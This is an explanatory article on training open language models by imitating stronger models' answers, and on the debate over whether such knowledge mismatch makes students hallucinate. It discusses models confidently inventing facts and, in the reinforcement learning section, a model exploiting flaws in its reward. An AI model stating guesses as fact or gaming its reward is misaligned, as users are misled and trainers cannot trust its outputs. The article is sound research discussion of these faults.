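# Fine-tuning open models on stronger models' answers, and the risk of knowledge mismatch

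## What the practice is and what knowledge mismatch means

Many open language models, which anyone can download and run, learned to answer users by imitating a stronger model's answers. Developers collect thousands or millions of answers from the stronger model, called the teacher, and train the weaker one, called the student, to reproduce them. The method is cheap and the student's answers read well. But since 2023, critics have argued that the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, and that a student trained to state such facts may start to state others for which it has no basis. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination. They disagree about whether and how this training causes more hallucinations, and whether the harm outweighs the gain.

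### From base model to assistant

Every such assistant starts as a base model, which its developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This stage, called pre-training, gives the model a great deal of factual information but no settled habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out that a base model given a question may answer it, add more questions, or remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary text. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *Self-Instruct* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, usually responded to written instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop.

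Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this behaviour. Developers assemble pairs of prompts and answers and continue the next-token training on those pairs. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the model so as to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

a sum that is small when the model gives each token of the supplied answer a high probability. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, and none for whether the model could have produced it unaided. SFT is therefore a form of behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour, with no reward for results.

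### The Alpaca recipe

People used to write the answers, which was slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues showed how to have a model write them, and most later recipes for synthetic instruction data (prompts paired with model-written answers) are based on their procedure. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, showed them to GPT-3 as examples and asked for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an answer to each new instruction, along with any input text the task needed. Filters removed instructions that overlapped too closely with earlier ones, tasks that involved images or graphs, and examples that gave the same input two different answers, leaving about 52,000 instructions. Two passes of training on this data raised GPT-3's score on a set of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 points. Because GPT-3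 was trained on its own output, the gain can hardly have come from new facts, and most of it must reflect a change in how the model used the knowledge it already had.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which a Stanford group released in March 2023, used the same procedure with a different teacher. It started from the same 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, write both the new instructions and the answers. According to the project notes, the pipeline was simpler than the original, with the teacher writing twenty instructions at a time and each instruction getting a single example. This produced 52,000 records, each with an instruction, an answer and, in about 40% of cases, an input such as an article to summarise. The student was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Training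 made three passes through the records and took three hours on eight graphics processors. The group had access only to the teacher's written text, not to its parameters or token probabilities, and a student trained in this way is called an imitation model.

### What later recipes add

In 2023 this was often the entire training recipe. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models*, a news article published soon after Alpaca, reported that every open model then available relied on instruction tuning alone. More recent pipelines use SFT as an early stage. The best-documented examples come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data with its models.

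In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with two passes over 939,344 prompts. People had written some of the answers, and leading models such as GPT-4o had written the rest. The second stage was preference training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a prompt with a better and a worse answer and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, using the model from before this stage as the reference point. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received a reward only when a program could confirm that an answer was correct. The tasks in this stage were mathematics problems and instructions with checkable conditions, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. None of them tested whether the model got dates or names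 right.

OLMo 3 follows the same order on a larger scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pre-trained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version that reasons before it answers, they then ran two passes of SFT over roughly 2.3 million examples. Many of these contain reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer) from two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. After this stage, further fine-tuning on traces from another strong model, Qwen3 32B, lowered performance. The team instead used those traces as the preferred answers in DPO pairs, with the rejected answers coming from a much smaller model in the same family. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

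Training now uses far more teacher-written text than it did in Alpaca's day, and some of that text now enters through preference training as well. The filters have also improved. Ettinger and colleagues removed incomplete reasoning, code that failed its tests, repetitive text and mentions of other developers' models. None of the filters they list compares the facts in an answer with the facts the student already has.

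### Knowledge mismatch

The criticism concerns that missing comparison. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated it with an example, retold by The Decoder, about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, *Solo*. Suppose that one base model was pre-trained on many articles about the film and another on none, and that both are then fine-tuned on the same question and correct answer. Fine-tuning strengthens a link that already exists in the first model. The second has no such link, so *Solo* is no better supported than any other plausible title, but training still pushes the model towards giving a title. At best it memorises this one, and at worst it picks up a general tendency to answer such questions whether or not it has the information.

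Knowledge mismatch occurs when a training answer states facts that the student's base model does not hold, as with the second model. The answer is true in both cases, so checking it against an encyclopaedia cannot reveal the mismatch, which depends on both the answer and the student.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, turn this into a definition that a program can apply. They split an answer into single claims and set aside whatever the prompt already supplied. The answer is aligned if every remaining claim is part of the base model's knowledge; otherwise it is mismatched. The claims include things the answer takes for granted, such as the three lines and syllable counts of a haiku when the prompt asks for one. They applied the test to 3,468 answers from a public collection of conversations, using the base version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba.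 Of the claims that depended on knowledge, they classed 79.4% as known to the model and about a fifth as unknown. Volunteers had written those answers, so mismatch also occurs in human-written data. There is more opportunity for mismatch when the teacher has much wider knowledge than the student.

Three other faults can produce similar errors, and they call for different remedies.

The teacher's answers may be wrong. Wang and colleagues judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable in a sample of 200 examples from Self-Instruct. A better teacher would avoid many of these errors but may make mismatch worse, because it usually has more knowledge that the student lacks.

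The student may lack a skill. For example, it might know every fact in a worked solution to a hard mathematics problem but be unable to work out the solution itself. Becker and colleagues exclude skill and style from their definition.

Finally, pre-training may have left the base model with a false belief, meaning that it reliably gives the same wrong answer. A training answer that repeated the error would count as aligned, because it matches what the model already holds, but it would still be false. A false belief is hard to distinguish from a guess by looking only at the model's answer. Taori and colleagues report that Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which was correct until 1974. LLaMA may have learned the old fact from old text, or fine-tuning may have encouraged a guess at the country's largest city. Finding out which happened would require questioning LLaMA before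 any fine-tuning.

### How researchers test what a model knows

In practice, testing whether a base model knows a fact means asking it the same question many times. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with short factual questions and a base version of Google's PaLM 2. Because a base model may not recognise a bare question as something to answer, they put four solved examples before each one, and they used ten different sets of examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and sixteen more sampled with some randomness, which gave 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if the correct answer never appeared among them, and 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown by this measure.

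The model answered some of the remaining facts more reliably than others. When asked who founded Science of Mind, its most probable answer was always the correct one, Ernest Holmes. For the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, it gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, with some sets of examples and Belmopan with others. For Scott McGrew's occupation, its most probable answers included "film director" and "actor", and the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the random draws. Gekhman and colleagues therefore sort facts into four grades, a scheme they call SliCK. The weakest of the known grades may include facts the model doesn't know, because there are few common occupations and 160 random draws could include the right one by luck.

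The top and bottom grades are more reliable. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of facts, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It correctly answered at most 3.2% of questions about unknown facts and, when training stopped early, at least 95% of those about the best-known facts. With fewer than ten sets of examples, they misclassified more facts that the model could produce as unknown. The 2026 study *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* uses the same test but keeps only the top and bottom grades. This avoids the doubtful cases but leaves out much of what a real dataset contains.

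Full-length answers need a different procedure because one paragraph may contain a dozen claims. Becker and colleagues have a stronger model write five questions about each claim, put each question to the base model twice, and have the stronger model judge whether the replies support the claim. They count a claim as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting reply and no more than two get a contradicting one, so two supporting replies out of ten can be enough. Any figure for how much of a dataset is "unknown" depends on the threshold chosen. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label hides partial knowledge and sensitivity to wording.

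### Three meanings of "effective"

When people argue about whether fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers works, they often conflate three measurements: how good the fine-tuned model's answers look to a rater, which tasks it can complete, and how far a user can trust its factual statements.

Alpaca's release already showed that the first and last of these can diverge. In a small blind comparison on everyday requests such as writing emails, rated by the five student authors rather than independent judges, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher, text-davinci-003, won 89. But the authors also wrote that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate often, even compared with its teacher.

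Lambert and colleagues' scores for the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model cover all three. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and PopQA contains short factual questions. All figures are percentages.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
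| AlpacaEval 2 (appeal to a judge) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K (task ability) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |

The later stages nearly tripled the model's score from the judge and improved its mathematics, but its recall of facts stayed the same. The later training would therefore look like a great success to someone who read only the first row, and useless to someone who read only the last.

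Even PopQA is an incomplete guide to trust, because it counts only correct answers, not what the model does in the other 71% of cases. A model that says "I don't know" to those questions, which researchers call abstention, is much safer to rely on than one that invents an answer to each. One of the measures that Becker and colleagues use treats a refusal as a fully accurate answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing more often. They therefore also report the number of refusals and the number of correct claims.

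Critics of fine-tuning open models on stronger models' answers argue that when the teacher knows more than the student, the training teaches the student to guess and to sound certain when it does. Defenders see the practice as a reliable and inexpensive way to give a weaker model abilities it would otherwise lack. Others consider it sound only if the training takes account of what the student already knows.

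## The argument that copying a better-informed model teaches guessing

Critics worry that a model can copy an expert's actions without having the information needed for those actions to make sense. This argument is older than Alpaca. In *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao made it about models that copy human experts. John Schulman made it about fine-tuning in a 2023 talk, and in April of that year Goldberg applied it to open models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models.

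### How the critics put it

Gao imagines a human demonstrator who has more common sense than the model. This person rarely needs to ask a question before acting. A model that copies the person will ask just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. When it then has to act without the missing information, the best it can do as an imitator is to weigh the possibilities by how likely they seem. If x is an action and h is the hidden information, the probability of each action is

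P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

Sampling an action from this distribution is equivalent to sampling a value of h, using the probabilities the model assigns to each value, and then acting as the expert would after observing that value. In effect, the model guesses a fact and then treats the guess as known.

Gao worries most that this happens without developers noticing. They could in theory prevent it by putting everything the expert knows into the prompt, but Gao considers this impractical because people rely on so much unstated information. When developers forget something, the model's output doesn't reveal the gap. Conversely, a model that has more knowledge than the expert will collect information it doesn't need and then make a decision no better than the expert's. Gao thinks this is less dangerous, though it could lead developers to underestimate the model. The gap can also be in skills. If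 there is a small penalty for using a calculator, a model that is worse than the expert at mental arithmetic will copy the expert's habits and use the calculator too seldom.

In Schulman's version of the argument, as The Decoder reported his talk, a language model contains a kind of knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them, and fine-tuning teaches it a function that operates on this store and outputs tokens. Fine-tuning on a fact already in the store, such as the genre of Star Wars, teaches the model to find the link and state it, without adding information. When the link is missing, as in the Han Solo example, the model learns to produce an answer anyway. The people who write training answers usually can't tell whether the model has the link. Schulman said the same problem arises when another model writes the answers, as in the Alpaca recipe. He predicted that a small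 network trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

Goldberg sets this out as a step-by-step argument. Developers want a model to answer from its own knowledge, but they do not know what it knows. SFT pushes the model towards the supplied answer whether or not it knows the fact. If it does, the training strengthens a useful habit of retrieving knowledge. If it doesn't, the model may simply memorise the question and answer, which is harmless but does not help with other questions. Or it may generalise, as developers normally hope, but the only behaviour it can generalise here is making up an answer. Since developers cannot separate the known cases from the unknown ones, Goldberg concludes that SFT alone cannot produce a truthful model. He writes that this argument, unlike others he considered, "provably holds".

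### What perfect imitation produces

Part of it can indeed be proved. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, studied simulated agents that learn from a teacher with a fuller view of the environment. The teacher sees the whole situation s, while the student sees only a part of it, o = f(s). Training minimises the cross-entropy between their choices, which is the same kind of loss as in SFT. They showed that the best possible student follows

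p_student(a | o) = E[p_teacher(a | S) | f(S) = o].

The student takes each action a as often as the teacher does on average across the situations that look the same to the student. The proof groups the situations the student cannot tell apart. Within a group, the student has to use a single set of probabilities q, and its average loss is −Σ p̄(a) log q(a), where p̄ is the teacher's average behaviour in that group. By Gibbs' inequality, this loss is smallest when q equals p̄.

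Averaging a better-informed teacher's good decisions can produce a bad one. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent would have to discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the winning door changes at random each round. The teacher knows which door wins and always opens it. A student without that knowledge learns to open one of the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It never tries the coded door, which would be its best choice, because the teacher never opens it.

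For a language model, saying "I don't know" is the equivalent of the coded door. It is the right choice for a poorly informed student, but a well-informed teacher rarely has reason to say it.

### The birthday example

Suppose the fine-tuning data includes questions about obscure people's birthdays. The teacher can recall every date, the student can recall none, and a person's name gives no clue to the date. A user then asks about someone who was not in the data. Given the student's information, the teacher's answer might be any of 365 dates (ignoring leap years). The averaging result therefore implies that the student gives each date a probability of 1/365 and "I don't know" a probability of zero, so it always names a date and is right about 0.3% of the time.

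It is worth checking what would happen to a more honest student. If it abstains with probability q and otherwise picks a date at random, its average loss on the teacher's answers is

log 365 − log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 5.90 for a student that never abstains and 6.59 for one that abstains half the time. It grows without limit as q, the probability of abstaining, approaches 1, so a student that always says it doesn't know gets the worst possible score.

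In the formula, the term log 365 is the loss from not knowing which date is correct, and the student can reduce it only by memorising dates one person at a time. The other term is the loss from failing to name any date, which a single change in behaviour removes for everyone, including people who are not in the data. A student can therefore memorise the dates it was trained on and also learn to name dates for everyone else, although Goldberg's two options suggest that these are alternatives.

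Self-knowledge would not solve the problem either. Suppose a student knows half the birthdays and can tell exactly which half. The teacher still answers every question, so the student imitates it best by giving the dates it knows and guessing the rest. The student has the information it needs to abstain, but no training example connects that information to the words "I don't know".

The guessing student is well calibrated in the sense that its probabilities match how often it is right. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, and each is correct about that often. But the user sees only one date and can't tell whether it was drawn at random or is one the model has learned. Gao's complaint about miscalibration concerns how confidently the model acts, which can be badly wrong even when its token probabilities are accurate.

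Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse a more general version of this example. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possibilities, and the training data gives that answer with some fixed probability and "I don't know" otherwise. They note that this question-and-answer data resembles distillation, which means training a student on a teacher's outputs. They prove that a calibrated model that learns such facts only from its training sample must have an error rate of at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The assumption that the model learns these facts only from the sample fits pre-training better than fine-tuning, since a student already has knowledge from elsewhere when fine-tuning begins.

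They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts: 3 July or 7 March (it wrote "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. The answers look much like the guessing student's, but DeepSeek-V3 went through several stages of training, so we cannot tell from the answers which stage was responsible.

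A similar problem can arise in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers instead of copying the teacher's, and the teacher scores them token by token. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that when the teacher can see extra material that the student cannot, such as a correct solution, matching the teacher's scores penalises the student for being as uncertain as the question alone justifies. Developers also tend to select this material from successful attempts, which makes the teacher's scores too optimistic. The student again lacks information the teacher has, though here it comes from the teacher's prompt rather than its stored knowledge.

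### When the teacher abstains

Real teachers have gaps too, and sometimes admit them. Suppose the teacher doesn't know 10% of the birthdays and says so, and the student can't predict which 10%. The averaging result then implies that the student will learn to abstain on 10% of questions, whether it knows every birthday or none.

| Teacher | Student | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
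| Knows every date | Knows none | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Admits not knowing 10% | Knows none | 0.2% | 89.8% | 10% |
| Admits not knowing 10% | Knows every date | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Goldberg pointed out both errors when he discussed copying GPT models. The open model (the student) and the OpenAI model (the teacher) probably know different facts, so the student may learn to make up answers when only the teacher knows them, and to say "I don't know" when only the student does. A developer could not detect either error by counting "I don't know" responses, because the student would give them as often as the teacher.

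In practice, a student can probably predict some of the teacher's gaps, since both models tend to know less about obscure people. If the teacher abstains on the most obscure tenth of names and the student can recognise them, the student will abstain on those names and no others. That is an improvement, but the student will still guess about everyone the teacher knows and it doesn't. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns more generally that a student can keep a teacher's answer style without its uncertainty behaviour, and so become easier to deploy but less trustworthy.

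Improving the teacher can therefore make this problem worse. A better-informed teacher abstains less often, so it gives the student fewer examples of abstention to copy, while the gaps in the student's own knowledge stay the same.

### How well the premises hold

Goldberg's premise that developers can't know what the model knows has weakened since 2023. Gekhman and colleagues' method of repeated questioning works well enough for short facts, and Becker and colleagues' version handles longer answers less reliably. The remaining problems are mostly cost and accuracy.

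The argument's premise is true. SFT pushes the student towards the answer whether or not the student knows it, and the push is strongest for facts the student doesn't know. If the answer is a single token to which the student gives probability p, the strength of the push is proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.1 for a fact the student already gives with probability 0.9, and 0.997, about ten times as much, for a birthday it can only guess at.

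It is less certain that the student learns a general habit of guessing. The averaging result describes a student that has minimised its loss perfectly over an unlimited supply of questions. Real fine-tuning makes a few passes through a limited set, so experiments have to measure how much of the change is memorised dates and how much is a readiness to name dates. Becker and colleagues interpret their experiments as confirming that answers beyond the base model's knowledge drive hallucination, while a commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's own InstructGPT results showed fewer hallucinations after SFT than after reinforcement learning.

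Other commenters questioned Schulman's picture of a fixed store of facts. One reader took him to be describing light fine-tuning that alters only the last layers of a network. If training adjusts every parameter, the reader argued, it can add the missing fact to the store, as pre-training does, and the model then has a sound basis for its answer. This is a fair point about the facts in the training set. After enough passes, a model could learn that the Han Solo film is called *Solo*. But another commenter replied that a model trained on the populations of some countries still doesn't know those of the countries left out, however well it learns the figures it is shown. Alpaca's records could cover only a tiny fraction of what users might ask, so full fine-tuning can reduce the number of unknown facts without removing the incentive to answer when a fact is missing.

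A more serious difficulty is that base models may already guess. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pre-training leads to errors even when the training text contains no false statements. In the birthday formula, a base model that always names a date has q = 0 from the start, so fine-tuning on the teacher's answers cannot make it guess more often. The critics could then claim only that fine-tuning is a good opportunity to teach a model when to abstain, and that copying a better-informed teacher wastes it. How much guessing the training adds depends on how often the base model answered questions before. Fine-tuning replaces its other responses with answers, which turns some harmless rambling into false statements.

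### Which requests the argument covers

Goldberg limits the argument to knowledge-seeking requests, such as asking for the common causes of flu, where the user expects a true answer from what the model has stored. He distinguishes these from two other kinds of request. In text-grounded requests, such as summarising or translating a passage, the prompt supplies the information, and in creative requests, such as writing a story, the user wants invention.

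The averaging result explains why summarising is mostly safe. If the teacher uses only the passage, and the student sees the same passage, there is no hidden information to average over. *RAIL* (2026), on training agents by imitation, gives the general condition: a student can match its teacher exactly if, given what the student sees, the teacher's action doesn't depend on anything else the teacher sees. Real requests can violate this condition even when they don't look like factual questions. When summarising, a teacher may add background that was not in the passage, and when writing a story, it may choose a real town and describe its streets. Even when a training record includes an input text, as many of Alpaca's do, the answer may go beyond it.

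The argument is also weaker where answers follow a rule. A commenter on Goldberg's essay brought up arithmetic, where fine-tuning on sums the model gets wrong might help it learn a procedure that works on new sums. Kalai and colleagues distinguish arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn, from tasks such as counting the letters in a word, where a better model can succeed. The critics' case is therefore strongest for isolated facts such as names, dates and titles, and much less clear for mathematics or programming.

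### Reinforcement learning and the problem of abstention

Goldberg wrote his essay to explain why developers use reinforcement learning when it is harder and more expensive than SFT. He first considered two other explanations. One is that SFT penalises a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstrator, which he found unconvincing because SFT works well in practice. The other is that reinforcement learning lets a model try an answer and find out that it is wrong, while demonstrations show only correct answers. Learning theory gives this second explanation some support, because a careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, but not if the learner can propose its own answers and have them checked.

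He thought the knowledge problem was a stronger reason than either. Under reinforcement learning, a model may sometimes guess correctly, but most invented answers will score badly. Over time it should learn to rely on the knowledge it has or to abstain, provided that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. Trainers don't have to find out in advance which facts the model has.

Paying people to score every answer would be too expensive for most developers of open models, so Goldberg proposed using a model to score them. Developers could train this model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, a text-grounded task that SFT can teach without encouraging guesses. The student would then write its own answers instead of copying the teacher's, and the scoring model would check whether the two agree.

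He was much less sure how to teach abstention. With SFT, developers who cannot see what the model knows can only teach crude substitutes, such as refusing all questions about people. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so a model that never writes "I don't know" is never rewarded for it, even when it would have scored better than a guess. Weihs and colleagues describe the same problem in their door example. The code they tested has ten digits with three possible values each, or 59,049 combinations, and a student that has learned to ignore the coded door is very unlikely to enter the right code by chance. They conclude that starting with imitation can be worse than not imitating at all.

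To avoid this, Goldberg suggested starting with some supervised examples of "I don't know" and then using reinforcement learning. He worried that the model might then abstain too often, and called this an open research question. Schulman similarly proposed using copying to teach a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. His proposal relies on his belief that models can tell, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer. He expected long answers to be harder, because they mix true and false statements, and because the reward models OpenAI then used predicted which of two answers a person would prefer but not how much more accurate the preferred answer was.

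Gao also saw reinforcement learning as a possible remedy, since a consistently overconfident model will earn less reward, but doubted that it would fix the problem without causing others. Developers find it hard to write a reward that captures everything they care about, and a model can learn to exploit the flaws in it. Combining copying with reinforcement learning might bring the problems of either method, both or neither, depending on how far the later training moves the model. Gao hoped for a penalty that would be small when the model corrected its confidence and large when it changed anything else. The standard penalty for moving away from the copied behaviour treats all changes alike, and Gao did not expect adjusting its strength to be enough.

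## The argument that copying a stronger model is cheap and works

Defenders of the practice point out that small university teams used it in 2023 to build convincing assistants for a few hundred dollars. By 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used it to make small models that beat far larger ones at competition mathematics. To explain these successes, some defenders say that fine-tuning brings out knowledge the student model already has, and others say that it teaches the student procedures it can apply to new questions. Under either explanation, the student can improve without learning many new facts from its teacher.

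### What it costs

Taori and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate Alpaca's 52,000 records, or about one cent each, and estimated that training cost less than $100. Later the same month, a group of university researchers released Vicuna, another assistant built on LLaMA. According to their blog post, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they trained it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a public website, so they did not have to pay for the answers. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight graphics processors and cost about $300. They rented spare computing capacity that the provider could withdraw at any time, and estimated that they would otherwise have paid around $1,000.

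Pre-training costs far more than fine-tuning. LMSYS puts it at 82,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) for the smallest LLaMA model, about 3,400 times the 24 GPU-hours used to fine-tune that model into Alpaca. At the price Taori and colleagues paid, at most about $4.20 per GPU-hour, the pre-training would have cost up to about $340,000. The two student projects were cheap because Meta had already paid for the base model and OpenAI for the teacher.

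Neither team worked out what the same data would have cost if people had written it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had large human-written datasets for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which a university group could not easily match. As a rough illustration, suppose a person needs ten minutes to write an answer and earns $15 an hour. Writing 52,000 answers would take about 8,700 hours, more than four years of full-time work, and cost $130,000. That is 260 times what Alpaca's records cost, so the teacher would still be much cheaper even if these assumptions were far off.

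Reasoning traces are much longer than Alpaca's answers, but they can be just as cheap to produce. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports spending 5,000 GPU-hours, which it values at $10,000, on a dataset of about 800,000 examples averaging more than 5,000 tokens each. This comes to little more than a cent per example. The figure covers only computing, and DeepSeek owned the teacher. Turning its base model into that teacher had cost $284,000, not counting pre-training.

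### How good the answers looked in 2023

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on scores from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role-play, estimation and coding. For each question, GPT-4 then compared Vicuna's answer with a competitor's and scored both out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, a ratio of 92%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, and better than LLaMA's and Alpaca's on more than 90%.

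A model with 92% of ChatGPT's score doesn't necessarily have 92% of its ability. LLaMA, a base model with no training in following instructions, scored 513 out of 800, so GPT-4 made little use of the bottom of the scale. Vicuna's total rose from 638 when GPT-4 compared it with ChatGPT to 704 when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca, which suggests GPT-4 was partly grading each answer against the other. The training answers, the questions and the judge also all came from OpenAI's models.

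LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It added that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics, and that Vicuna might not be factually accurate. GPT-4 did rate Vicuna's answers much higher than those of the model it started from, and often as high as ChatGPT's. But the scores don't show whether Vicuna had gained ability or only a more pleasing style, which researchers at Berkeley soon investigated.

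### Bringing out what the base model already has

One explanation for such a large improvement after a day's training is that the base model already had most of what it needed. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough.

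To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The questions covered many subjects, and the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

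Crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answers to Alpaca's more often than the reverse, although LIMA had trained on a fraction of the data. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which had written Alpaca's training answers, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. In further experiments with a smaller LLaMA model, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied questions and better answers improved the results, but more examples of the same kind did not.

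People wrote LIMA's training answers, so it doesn't directly support copying a stronger model. Its success against Alpaca even suggests that most of Alpaca's teacher-written records were unnecessary. But defenders of copying can still use LIMA to answer critics. If fine-tuning only has to teach a manner of answering, developers can use a small dataset and need not try to add facts. A thousand answers also leave far less room for knowledge mismatch than Alpaca's 52,000.

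The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim about knowledge, because the crowd workers' preferences do not show whether LIMA had gained or lost any facts. Answer length may also have influenced the workers. Many of LIMA's training answers were long, while Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, still presents LIMA's conclusion as a lesson in how a few good examples can teach more than many poor ones. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews research published after LIMA and concludes that much of the difference between base models and their fine-tuned versions lies in a narrow range of stylistic tokens, but it also argues that reasoning may not be as superficial as this earlier work suggested.

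### Why a procedure may transfer when a fact does not

The other explanation gives the teacher a larger role, because a student that sees the teacher's working may learn a method it can use on new questions. In an early attempt at this in 2023, Microsoft Research asked GPT-4 to explain its answers step by step, then trained a 13-billion-parameter student, Orca, on the explanations.

One of DeepSeek's training examples shows how this could work. The problem asks for the only positive whole number n that makes the smallest value of a certain sum a whole number, given that some of the quantities in the sum add up to 17. The trace shows that the smallest value is √(n⁴ + 17²). If this equals a whole number m, then

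m² − n⁴ = (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289.

The only ways to factor 289 are 1 × 289 and 17 × 17, and the trace covers both. The second would make n zero, so the first must be right, and it gives m = 145 and n = 12. The next step is to check the result by putting 12 back into the formula.

If the problem had used 15 instead of 17, a student that had learned the method would still solve it. It would factorise 225, try the factor pairs and find that 3 × 75 gives n = 6, whereas a student that had memorised the answer 12 would be wrong. Learning a fact such as one person's birthday, by contrast, doesn't help a student work out anyone else's.

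The written steps also reduce the hidden information that causes the problem critics describe. During SFT, the student learns to predict each line of the trace with all the earlier lines as input. Once the trace contains the equation above, the next step depends mainly on that equation and ordinary algebra, so the student has much of the information the teacher used. When a teacher generates a birthday, by contrast, it uses a stored fact that appears nowhere in the earlier text.

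Methods such as factorising, trying cases and checking a result also come up in many problems, so training reinforces them repeatedly, whereas an obscure date may appear only once. A student model can check a calculation by putting the answer back into the equation, but it has no similar way to check a date it has recalled.

The distinction is not absolute, because methods depend on facts too. A trace may use a theorem that the student has never learned, or skip a step that is easy for the teacher. The student may then learn to write a plausible next line without a sound reason for it. Traces about factual questions are riskier still, since a student that hasn't learned the relevant facts can still copy the way the teacher appears to search its memory.

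Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that the student's performance depended heavily on the overall structure of the reasoning trace, including its checks and changes of direction. Changing the content of individual steps made little difference, even when they trained on incorrect solutions or removed words typical of reasoning. This suggests that students can learn a way of working without learning every statement in the trace, so the teacher's mistakes may do less harm.

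The same results may also support LIMA's explanation. Li and colleagues needed relatively little data, and their method worked even when they trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original model unchanged. If so little training can produce long, careful reasoning, the base model may already have had many of the skills and needed only to learn when to use them. The two explanations are compatible, and how much each one accounts for probably depends on the student and the task.

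### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the main evidence that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can teach procedures. Its teacher was R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long reasoning traces largely through reinforcement learning. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek discarded any that were incorrect, hard to read or written in a mix of languages. This left about 600,000 examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, some reused from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

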